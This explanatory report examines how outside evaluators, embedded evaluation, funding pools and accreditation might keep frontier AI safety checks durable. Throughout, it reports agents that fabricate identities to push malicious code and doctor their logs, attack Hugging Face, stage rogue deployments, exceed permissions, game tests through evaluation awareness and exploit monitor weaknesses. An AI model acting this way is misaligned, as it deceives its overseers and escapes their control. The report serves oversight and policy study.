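# Durable safety measures for advanced AI: what independent investigators propose and what stands in the way

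## What would make a safety measure last, and who is proposing it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, including unreleased models (the trained programs that these systems are built on). A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The companies test their own models for danger and let some outsiders run further tests, review the companies' statements about risk and look into incidents. Most of this outside work happens with the company's permission and on terms it has accepted.

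A safety measure can be a test, a monitoring system, a public promise or a law. It is durable if it keeps working when the model, the company's interests, its competitors or the government change. Many measures work when first adopted, but it is much harder to make one that lasts through these changes.

### Agents, misalignment and loss of control

An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, using tools such as code, browsers and accounts. If someone asks it to fix a bug in a program, for example, it decides which files to open and which commands to run. Its mistakes can therefore take effect before anyone has checked its work.

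A model is misaligned when it pursues ends that its developers and users did not intend. It may pursue them very competently. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests agents, rates misaligned behaviour on two scales. Overreach is how far an agent knowingly went beyond what the user allowed, for example by breaking out of a sandbox, the sealed-off computing environment in which developers run tests. Deceptiveness covers the steps it took to hide this, such as lying to the user or erasing evidence.

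Glyn Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, relays an account by the UK AI Security Institute, a government-funded body, of an incident during its testing. An agent tried to slip malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a real maintainer for approval. After a public challenge, it altered the record of its actions to make itself look innocent.

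Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably stop or correct AI systems. It can happen even if nobody wants it. METR describes two ways this could happen: decision-makers fail to see the danger coming, or some see it but cannot agree with the others on how to avert it.

Much of the concern is about internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, often before any public release. A model used this way may work close to the systems that train and supervise its successors. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) warns that a misaligned model might start running somewhere in the company outside its developers' control, or might try to corrupt the next model.

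### How large the risk is

People who closely follow the same incidents interpret them very differently. Information Age reported that more than 1,250 AI researchers, some from the leading companies, signed an open letter in July 2026. The letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, warned that the world may need the option of buying time. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, helped investigate that month's attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Moody quotes her as writing that, compared with the cheating of six months earlier, the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. Her impression is informed, but nobody can check it because there is no scale for measuring how close an incident comes to a takeover.

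Moody objects to the word "rogue" because it portrays software as a person who has turned on an employer, which makes for good headlines but hides the issues that matter. He has a point, since a reader who pictures a mutiny will wonder what the agents wanted, and may never ask who set the task, why the sandbox failed to contain them or when the company found out. In another incident, OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki as a message board, and Moody notes that OpenAI seems to have known for months before disclosing it. But he admits that he cannot see how to avoid human terms for part of the Hugging Face attack, in which some agents pressed others to sacrifice their own tasks for the group.

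Other sceptics point to failures that can be explained by agents handling instructions badly, without any hidden aim. TechCentral.ie describes two agents that were told to relay messages to each other, carried on for at least nine days and left behind background processes that never ended. Another agent spotted an impersonator in one chat channel, but when it met the same impersonator in a new channel, it believed the display name and deleted its own saved memory on request. Joe Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, goes further and dismisses predictions that AI will destroy humanity as "crank claims". He objects to how close the scrutineers are to the industry, not to scrutiny itself.

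The evidence from the incidents is mixed. Agents have deceived people and worked together without permission, which ordinary software faults do not explain well, but the damage has been modest. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, who want a federal agency to investigate such cases, acknowledge this in an article covered in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, but they attribute it to luck.

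The disagreement matters more for some measures than for others. Miles Brundage, in *The Launch of AVERI*, argues that outside checks make sense even if AI is a "normal technology" like electricity. Whole industries grew up to make electrical goods safe, and the people who built them didn't need to fear that electricity would end the world. His argument works well for routine auditing. It gives weaker support to more demanding proposals, such as stationing outsiders permanently inside companies or setting standards that bind every country. A real chance of losing control would justify those proposals, but runaway message loops hardly would.

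### Who the investigators are

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, studies the most advanced agents to judge whether their developers are on course to lose control of them. It began by measuring what agents can do, and more recently has also studied whether they might act in ways no human intended and whether anyone would notice. It has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Donors pay for nearly all of its work, and according to METR's *Updates* they committed around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. METR accepts no money from AI companies, but it uses a large amount of free access to their models.

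Redwood Research, also a nonprofit, works mainly on "AI control", the design of safeguards that should hold even if the model is working against them. Redwood's *Pioneering threat assessment and mitigation for AI systems* describes an early experiment in which GPT-4 played the part of a deceptive model while researchers tested ways to catch the backdoors it hid in code. Redwood advises Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and its chief scientist investigated the Hugging Face attack with two METR staff.

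Apollo Research works on scheming, which its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) defines as AI models covertly subverting their developers in pursuit of unintended goals. It tested OpenAI's o1 model before release in 2024 and, according to its *About Apollo*, ran evaluations for all the major labs in 2025. It is now a public benefit corporation, a business with a stated public purpose, and offers a tool for monitoring coding agents alongside its research.

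Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a think tank, in January 2026 to press for external audits of frontier AI (Fortune, 2026). AVERI aims to work out what a good audit would be and to get companies, insurers and governments to demand one. It plans some pilot audits but does not intend to become the industry's auditor. Its donors include non-executive employees of frontier AI companies, a source of funding that METR refuses.

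The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the only government body in this group, tests frontier models and publishes guidance on how to test them. The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of evaluators. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, the nonprofit founded and chairs the Forum, which in December 2025 issued its first standard, AEF-1, on the minimum conditions for an independent evaluation. The Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) calls on every frontier company to accept embedded evaluators, outsiders with continuing, employee-like access.

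METR, Redwood, Apollo and AVERI are private organisations with no legal right to enter a company or demand its records. US federal investigators can compel evidence after a plane crash, but according to Arnold and Llerena, no US agency has both the mandate and the expertise to do the same after an AI incident. They also wrote that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the Hugging Face attack did so with OpenAI's consent. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues more broadly that claims about AI safety still rest on evaluations by the companies themselves or by assessors they have picked.

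### Five questions about durability

Writing in September for herself and not for METR, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies should manage their own safety as well as they can, and slow down alone where they must. But she thinks that reducing the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and keeping it there, will probably take shared technical standards enforced on the whole industry, within and across countries. She does not think anyone is ready to write these standards, because the science is young and companies' claims are too vague to verify. She wants investigators to produce and publish evidence first.

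Her "probably" is fair, since nobody has tried this for AI. Brundage makes an argument for common standards that is familiar from other industries, which is that if all competitors follow the same rules, no one gets ahead by cutting corners. But even if regulators enforced a standard everywhere, it could still stop working, because they wrote it for last year's models or because newer models had learned to get past it. There are therefore five questions to ask about a proposed measure.

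1. Does it still work when the model changes? A developer can update a system after release, connect it to web search or let customers retrain it for a special purpose. Outsiders can build new tools around it. UK AISI has for this reason proposed testing at intervals over a system's whole life, whenever a change is big enough to raise the risk.

2. Does it still work when the company wants to withdraw? On 12 September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to give embedded evaluators employee-level access. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements, since no one had forced OpenAI to sign them, but judged that they fell short of the pledge. Under one of them, as Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains, six Apollo staff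 will work inside OpenAI for four months with limits on what they may see. A company that came to regret such a deal would not have to break it. It could let the four months run out.

3. Does it still work when a competitor does not follow? A careful company pays in time and money, and a less careful one may take its customers. The harm from losing control would not stop at the customers of whichever company caused it, either, so good practice at three companies gives limited comfort if a fourth ignores it. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* warned that the world has neither the technical nor the political tools to slow all the developers together.

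4. Does it still work when owners or governments change? New owners may not feel bound by what the old management promised, and a new government can change what its agencies are for. In November 2024 nine countries and the European Union set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It has since dropped "Safety" from its name. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) describes a new focus on the science of evaluation and on helping businesses and governments to adopt AI with confidence. Better measurement may well make AI safer, so the new name does not prove a retreat. It does show how quickly governments can redefine a body on which others had begun to rely.

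5. Does it still work when AI systems get better at defeating it? A bridge does not try to pass its inspection. A model might, and Cotra points out that when a model does well on a test of alignment, it is hard to tell whether training improved its behaviour or taught it to game the test. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, told the US Senate in September 2026 that the tools for detecting misaligned AI are getting worse, according to Apollo Research's *Our blog*. Monitoring has weak points as well. One METR employee and one from Redwood spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities. What two people can find in three weeks, a capable model might find too.

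### The questions applied to a single pre-release test

In the simplest outside check, a company gives an evaluator access to the finished version of a model shortly before release. The evaluator sets it tasks, looks for dangerous abilities or behaviour and writes up the results, and the company decides whether to release the model. METR published summaries of evaluations of this kind for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September, even though it had argued in January 2025 that pre-release testing is not an adequate way to manage the risk. This is not a contradiction, because such a test can find a real danger in the version tested but covers little else.

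A test of a finished model is out of date once the model changes. It also comes too late for anything that happened before the finished version existed. Apollo Research points out that a test of the final version could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development, while the model was still inside the company.

The test is also unreliable if the model can recognise it. Apollo Research uses the term evaluation awareness for a model's ability to tell a test from real use and adjust its behaviour accordingly. If such a model is also capable of deception, it could look harmless to the evaluator and act differently after release. A clean result could then mean either that the model is safe or that it is hiding what it would do, and repeating the test would not show which. The evaluator would need more information, including about the model's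 internal workings. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that Apollo, METR and the US government's testing centre lack the time and model access for rigorous testing.

One company's test also does not oblige its rivals to run one, and if they do, the results may not be comparable. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledged in 2025 that there were no technical standards for these evaluations and that assessors designed their studies differently.

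That leaves a company that wants to withdraw and a change of owner or government. A published result survives all of these, and a new owner can read it. But if the next test depends only on goodwill, the company or whoever buys it can decline to invite anyone.

A law requiring the test would solve part of this problem. It would bind the company, any new owners and every rival within its jurisdiction, unless a later government repealed it. But it would not address a model that changes after the test or detects that it is being tested. More frequent testing with deeper access could track the model through training, internal use and later updates, and would make deception harder. Without a law requiring it, though, that testing could end whenever the company withdrew permission.

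## Choosing outside investigators and giving them access

An outside body usually starts with a small job at an AI company and gets wider access later, as METR did at Anthropic. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts, some unredacted, of a report arguing that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on more material: five passages that Anthropic cut from the public version of its February 2026 risk report, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. In March 2026, according to METR, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An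 update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun working at the company with employee-like access.

### What the two sides have to settle first

The first consideration is the scope of the investigation. Each of METR's written reviews covered one report or a section of one, so METR could be right about everything it checked and still miss a danger elsewhere in the company. A wider scope would include how the company trains its models, how it uses them internally and whether it keeps its promises.

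The evaluator then needs access to models, records and people. Albert Ziegler is head of AI at the security company XBOW, and his team gets early access to unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI. He says in 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese write-up of a CNBC story, that sending a model requests and reading its replies can show whether it can do something dangerous. To judge whether the whole system is dangerous, he might also need the instructions and tools around the model, its permissions, its safety controls and the logs of what it tried to do. Even then, a serious risk might appear only under a combination of conditions that no tester had created.

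Staff can explain what the records leave out, such as a worry that somebody raised in a meeting and then dropped. How freely they talk depends on the conditions of the interview. An engineer may be franker alone than with a company lawyer in the room. An evaluator who has to arrange every interview through management also reveals to management where the inquiry is heading.

In return for access, the evaluator has to keep the company's secrets, which makes it a target for anyone who wants them. In August 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public AI models and later probed its infrastructure, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. If evaluators work on the developer's computers, the secrets stay in one place, but the developer could watch which files they open.

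The company and the evaluator also have to agree on what the public can read. Editorial control means that the evaluator alone decides what its report concludes. This does little good if the company can block publication or black out so much of the evidence that the conclusion looks unsupported. In its review of the February report, METR tried to mark where a conclusion rested on evidence that outsiders could not see, and it included a section on redaction decisions. Readers still had to take the hidden evidence on trust, but they knew which conclusions depended on it.

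The last issues are payment and the right to end the arrangement, which affect everything else. An evaluator that could soon lose its fee or its access may soften its criticism, even if the contract lets it write whatever it likes.

### Amodei's offer and the comparison with banks

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that every frontier company take in embedded evaluators with "ongoing, employee-like access". He committed Anthropic to doing so whether or not the others followed. The essay mainly argues for slowing AI development, and he wants the evaluators so that outsiders can verify a company's promises about its pace. They would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents and help assess both how it trains its models and the finished products. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants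 outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, described the access as "permanent", which is stronger than Amodei's "ongoing". Ongoing access may last for years, but calling it that does not commit anyone to keeping it.

Fuller terms emerged a month later. According to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), six METR researchers have Anthropic laptops, space in its offices and internal tools roughly like those of the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. METR will publish its own assessments of the company's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can demand redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, including customer data, legally privileged communications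 and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

That is far more than METR had in 2025. Amodei wrote that embedded evaluators have a precedent in banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's employees, and Anthropic repeated the comparison in October. Julie Andersen Hill, a specialist in bank regulation and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, thinks embedded evaluation and bank supervision are fundamentally different. Government examiners at a large American bank can look at its systems and talk to its staff, as METR can at Anthropic. But according to 凤凰网's account of her views, they can also order the bank to stop an activity, limit its growth, force changes in its management and, in extreme cases, close it. The Federal Reserve limited Wells Fargo's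 growth from 2018 to 2025, after a scandal over accounts that employees had opened without customers' consent.

Amodei's evaluators can investigate and report, but they have no legal power to stop Anthropic from training or releasing a model. Ziegler said his own team has no veto either, but by documenting a risk the developer missed, it can at least make sure the developer knows about the risk when deciding whether to release a model.

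Bank examiners also have a secure position that Amodei's evaluators lack, because a bank cannot pick its examiners, turn them away or refuse to pay the fees that fund them. Hill said that if an AI company chooses its evaluators, controls what they see and can ignore their conclusions, the result looks much like an internal compliance department, which Anthropic could set up on its own.

METR has one advantage over American bank examiners, because it can publish its findings. The examiners keep their reports and ratings confidential, so depositors do not normally find out that their bank has done badly. Publicity is the main way for a body without legal powers to put pressure on a company, but it works only if customers, investors or governments act on what they read.

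Legal powers don't guarantee effective supervision either. Hill acknowledged that supervisors have failed to prevent major bank failures and that, after a crisis, critics often accuse them of having been too close to the banks. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that its supervisors had not fully grasped how vulnerable the bank was and had not pushed hard enough on the problems they did find. Hill also warned that continuing supervision is expensive and that large companies can absorb the cost more easily than small rivals. Some critics of Anthropic and OpenAI suspect that this advantage is part of why supervision appeals to those companies.

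The banking precedent therefore supports putting outsiders inside the company, but it does not make them supervisors. Amodei cited it only to support embedding outsiders, and he called on governments to require other companies to match Anthropic's commitment. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) went further and made embedded evaluators one of five principles for legislation.

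### The AI Evaluator Forum's five conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay. More than 100 people signed it, including Arvind Narayanan, who argues that AI is a normal technology, and Daniel Kokotajlo, known for a scenario in which AI soon escapes human control. People who disagree about how large the danger is can evidently still agree on what makes a check credible. Some of the other signatories run evaluation organisations that would gain work from the proposal, so they have an interest in who qualifies. The letter sets out five minimum conditions.

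1. Evaluators should be meaningfully independent, with full editorial control, and should disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. Frontier companies should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them or make any reward depend on their findings.

2. Each company should take in several organisations with different expertise. It should let them make public where they disagree with each other or with its employees.

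3. Evaluators should publish their methods and findings, the access they had and the broader terms of the work. They should be able to speak directly and promptly to the company's board. The company may request redactions through a process with a time limit, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.

4. The company should not retaliate against evaluators for reasonable methods or unflattering conclusions. They need protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that they can expect to continue after a bad report.

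5. Access should match that of the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including the same systems, data, tools and offices. Evaluators should be able to talk candidly with relevant staff one to one. The exceptions are for sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

Anthropic's offer is hard to score as a whole because the company has engaged several evaluators on different terms. Besides METR, they include SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. In October, Anthropic was also in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face.

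| Condition | What Anthropic offers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | METR takes no money from AI companies. Anthropic pays Accenture, which is also a major customer. | METR: mostly met. Accenture: not met. |
| Several evaluators | Anthropic has engaged METR, SecureBio and Accenture and is talking to others. | Mostly met |
| Transparency | METR publishes without a veto and may criticise redactions. The terms that Сизов reports include no direct line to the board. | Partly met |
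| No retaliation | Donors fund METR, so Anthropic cannot cut its income, but it can end the access. It could also stop paying Accenture. | METR: partly met. Accenture: weak. |
| Access | METR's tools and workspace roughly match those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. | Mostly met on paper |

Anthropic can redact legally privileged communications, which the letter's permitted exceptions do not include. Companies often ask lawyers to direct an internal investigation after something goes wrong, and they may then claim privilege over much of what it finds. This category, though narrow, could therefore keep a lot of evidence from outsiders when they most want to see it.

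Accenture scores worst. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced the deal on the same day that the letter came out. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead work that includes attacking models to find their weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. But *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. Anthropic argues that Accenture knows how businesses use AI in practice, and this may well help it notice problems that researchers miss. But Accenture also has a commercial reason to hope that the models do well, and the letter's first condition rules out this kind of relationship.

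### Social ties, staffing and revocable access

METR does better in the table, but it also has severe critics. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not meaningfully independent, that it is understaffed, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. Gyges thinks presenting METR as a real check looks suspiciously like an attempt to evade oversight.

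Some of the evidence for the first charge comes from METR itself. It disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges credits METR for its candour but thinks the disclosure understates the problem. Under accounting standards, an auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest, and METR would probably have to recuse itself on that test. In 2016 Ernst & Young paid $9.3 million to settle charges from US regulators that two partners had become too close to clients, one through friendship and the other through a romance.

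*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) describes further ties. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also left to work at METR. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. This timing answers the complaint about this investigation but would not answer one about METR's later work on OpenAI.

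AI companies and safety officials defended the ties more generally, telling Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit and that people from the leading companies are well suited to judge what models can do. Both points are true, and they explain why the ties exist. But a former employee who knows which questions to ask may still be reluctant to embarrass a friend.

Cooling-off periods are a common remedy. In the United States, a senior bank examiner generally has to wait a year after leaving the regulator before taking a job at a bank they examined. The same rule for AI evaluators would stop them from writing gentle reports in the hope of being hired, though a strict version could leave nobody qualified to do the work. A milder rule would let METR hire former Anthropic employees but keep them off assessments of Anthropic for a year or two. It should also cover shares,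 because former employees often keep theirs, and Anthropic itself says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

Evaluators also face political criticism. Critics have singled out people at METR and other evaluators for their links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long treated AI as a grave danger. Some White House officials and AI executives also regard the existing safety groups as too close to the leading companies. An evaluator committed to the movement might exaggerate a risk, while one close to the company might play it down, and there is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel out. Publishing the evidence helps with both, because readers can then check a finding without guessing at the evaluator's motives.

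Gyges's point about staffing is well founded. Six people cannot follow everything that happens in a company with thousands of employees. In 2012 the US Comptroller of the Currency told the Senate that his agency had about 65 examiners on site at JPMorgan Chase, yet they did not prevent the bank's multibillion-dollar "London Whale" trading loss that year. METR says it reviewed one section of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report on 20 October and another on 5 November, which suggests how long the work takes. Some of the delay may have come from waiting for documents or negotiating with Anthropic, so it does not prove a shortage of people. But a review that arrives two or three months after the report will be partly out of date if Anthropic has changed its models in the meantime.

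A small team can still be useful if it chooses its targets well. One person found new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's monitoring in three weeks. But six people cannot certify that the rest of the company is safe, and readers may take their presence to mean they have.

METR previously said in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had not meant to claim it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. It described its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots and its main purpose as developing the science of evaluation. METR has since taken on a bigger job, but Gyges's strongest objections are to the role Amodei has given METR, more than to anything METR has claimed for itself.

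Anthropic can revoke METR's access, and there is little to say in its defence except that doing so would be embarrassing. How embarrassing would depend on the contract. If Anthropic had to give several months' notice and state its reasons, and METR could publish what it had found so far, a withdrawal would at least alert everyone else. Quietly declining to renew the contract would attract much less attention. Henry Papadatos, who runs the nonprofit SaferAI, told Curi that he does not think the companies' goodwill is enough.

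### Who pays the evaluators

METR avoids one obvious conflict of interest by refusing the companies' money. But the roughly $71 million that donors have committed must fund much more than its work at Anthropic, including METR's research into how much AI is speeding up AI development. Donors can also change their minds or have strong views about AI. It would be odd to rely on charity indefinitely to inspect some of the world's richest companies.

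Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity, about fourteen times what METR's donors committed. That could train a lot of evaluators, but evaluators paid by the company they evaluate may start to treat it as a customer. This can happen even without a bribe, because staff will notice which reports lead to more work. Anthropic accepts this objection. Stanciuc reports that it is funding the work directly while saying that the money ought to come from a pooled fund or from government, neither of which yet exists as a source of funding for this purpose.

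In October Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not depend on the company financially or operationally. Accenture might well pass that test, because even if it received all of Anthropic's $1 billion, the $200 million a year would be a tiny share of its annual revenue of around $70 billion. But the test doesn't cover Accenture's work helping clients deploy AI, which gives it reasons to stay on good terms with a leading supplier, whatever it earns from evaluations.

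There is good evidence from outside AI that payment arrangements matter. In 2013 Esther Duflo and three co-authors published a two-year experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit even when the true figure was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had some of their readings checked. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories then reduced their pollution. The researchers made these changes together, so the experiment does not show how much pooled payment would achieve by itself. AI evaluators also have a harder job, because nobody can check a judgement about misalignment by repeating a measurement, as they can with emissions.

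A similar pool for AI could charge every frontier company according to its size and have independent trustees pick the evaluator and set the fee. The company under evaluation would have no say in whether the contract continued. Getting every company to join would be difficult, and one that disliked its evaluator could leave a voluntary pool, so a durable pool would probably need a law requiring membership.

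Government funding would remove the customer relationship but leave the evaluators' budget to politicians, who may lose interest or want a particular answer. Insurers are another possible source of funding. An insurer that expects to pay for accidents wants to know the real risk. But no insurer could cover the damage from the worst outcomes, such as a serious loss of control, so insurers have little financial reason to study them.

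### Accreditation and a body to inspect the evaluators

A company that has to hire an evaluator could still choose a weak one. With accreditation, a recognised body would check an evaluator's skills, security and independence before the evaluator started work. At present many kinds of organisation could claim the role. Curi mentions contractors such as Booz Allen along with the specialist groups. She also reports Elon Musk's suggestion that American and Chinese developers review each other's models, and a former Trump adviser's proposal to bring in the programmer John Carmack.

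Evaluators need competence as well as access and independence. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, comments that expertise and repeatable tests matter too. Eric Syphard, who leads AI at Booz Allen, told Curi that many evaluations omit important measures, such as how often a model introduces security flaws into software or how much its answers vary with the prompt. An accrediting body could require evaluators to cover these points.

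A body that accredits evaluators might insist on whatever is easiest to document. A large consulting firm can produce certificates and written procedures more easily than a nonprofit of a few dozen researchers, even if the researchers are better at catching a deceptive model. Anthropic notes that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard is a start, and METR, SecureBio and Transluce adopted it early. But if the Forum accredited evaluators, it would be judging its own members.

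Accountants faced this problem a generation ago. American audit firms used to review each other, and Deloitte gave Arthur Andersen a clean review around the time that Andersen's client, the energy company Enron, collapsed. Congress responded in 2002 by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Firms that audit listed companies must register with the board, which sets standards, regularly inspects samples of their audits, and can fine firms or bar them from auditing those companies. Listed companies and brokers fund the board through compulsory fees.

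A board like this for AI evaluators could reopen some of their assessments and check whether the evaluators tested what they said they did, followed up worrying results and disclosed their ties. Enron is a good argument for setting one up before a disaster. But the PCAOB only inspects auditors, and companies still pay their own auditors directly, so a copy of it would leave Accenture's conflict in place. The board would also need inspectors who understand frontier AI at least as well as the evaluators do, and because the field is so small, it would have to hire many of them from METR, Apollo and the AI companies.

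Creating such a board by law would protect it from the companies more than from politicians. In 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and moved its duties to the Securities and Exchange Commission, but the Senate dropped the provision.

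## Assessing a company's risks at regular intervals and publishing the evidence

Evaluators have usually assessed one model shortly before its release. In its November progress report, METR (2025) chose entity-based assessment, which covers a whole company's risk at a given time. METR would assess each company's loss-of-control risk, repeat this at intervals and combine the results into public reports on the entire industry.

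Just before release is the wrong time to look for risks from misalignment, because a misaligned agent could do harm during internal deployment, months before a release or without one. Testing at that point makes sense for misuse, since customers can misuse a model only once the company sells it.

The danger also depends on things that no test of a model measures, such as how many agents the company runs, what they have permission to do and whether anyone responds to an alarm. Two companies could use identical models and face very different risks. But assessing risks at regular intervals instead of at each release has a drawback. Before a release, the company has to decide whether to go ahead, and a bad test result can delay it. If an evaluator reports the same result at another time, the company doesn't have to decide anything in response unless it has promised in advance to act.

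### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR first tried the approach in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the four companies from 16 February to 16 March. METR wanted to know whether agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents keeps running on its own without the company's knowledge or permission, and how hard this would be to stop.

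Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the unedited reasoning a model writes out as it works). Each also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how its staff used and monitored AI, and the pace of progress. METR then wrote a private report for each company. After the companies decided which non-public details METR could disclose, METR wrote the public report. A week before publishing it in May, METR sent the companies a draft to notify them, not to get their approval, and made minor edits in response to their comments.

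METR sorted its evidence into means, motive and opportunity. Means covers the harmful things agents were capable of doing. METR drew on six benchmarks (standardised tests), four of them its own, and on eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. According to METR's *Progress Report March - June 2026*, agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. For example, they could recreate complex programs without seeing the original code. They did much worse on tasks that required strategic judgement, stealth or anticipating an opponent, all of which a rogue deployment would probably need.

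To assess motive, METR collected 44 incidents from documents that companies had published, private reports to METR, and METR's own tests, on which agents had cheated. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their permissions to finish the task or appear to have finished it. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power. The incidents are not a random sample, so nobody can calculate from them how often agents misbehave, and "routinely" is METR's judgement. METR put little weight on staged demonstrations of misalignment or on benchmarks of a model's tendency to misbehave, which seems sensible because a model may recognise either as a test.

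Opportunity depends on the company's safeguards. The most advanced models still had to reason in words to solve hard problems, so a monitor that read their reasoning was likely to work. Real monitoring systems had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but they varied in quality and had weaknesses that a capable attacker could exploit. Readable reasoning may not last as a safeguard, because a company could adopt a design that reasons at length without writing anything down.

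METR concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, which falls well short of saying that one was likely. It also concluded that the agents could not have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active investigation by the company, or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. That reassurance depends on someone at the company first becoming suspicious enough to investigate.

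The assessment also went out of date quickly. Its information was already two months old when METR published it, and METR expected agents to be able to start much more robust rogue deployments in the coming months. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. METR tentatively planned a second round for late 2026. At that interval, a company could train and start using several new models between assessments.

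### What the companies could withhold from the pilot

The companies had no right to approve the public report. This was an improvement, since METR had needed approval for some of its earlier reports. But until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could leave the pilot for any reason, and METR would not tell anyone it had left.

If five companies had joined and the one with the worst safeguards had left in April, the public would have read about the other four and had no way of knowing about the fifth. There is no sign that this happened, but a silent exit would not leave any.

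Companies could also remove or anonymise non-public details. METR disclosed a removal only when it judged the missing detail highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledged that some interesting supporting details were omitted without notice. It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the assessment. METR explained that it depends on good working relationships with the companies. One reader commented on the summary that METR needs the relationship more than the companies need the evaluation.

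These terms should lower a reader's confidence in some claims more than others. The companies had several chances to soften the findings, so a worrying one that survived is probably sound. A reassuring finding deserves more caution, because it depends on METR having seen whatever might have contradicted it. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the public report left out nothing important to its conclusions. This helps, but readers cannot check it.

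### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

A cheaper way to assess a company is to have an outsider review a risk report that the company writes itself. METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports since October 2025. During the first review, METR's follow-up questions helped Anthropic notice an internal miscommunication about training methods that might have made its models' reasoning harder to monitor. In March 2026, METR reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 and found that the report generally presented its evidence clearly.

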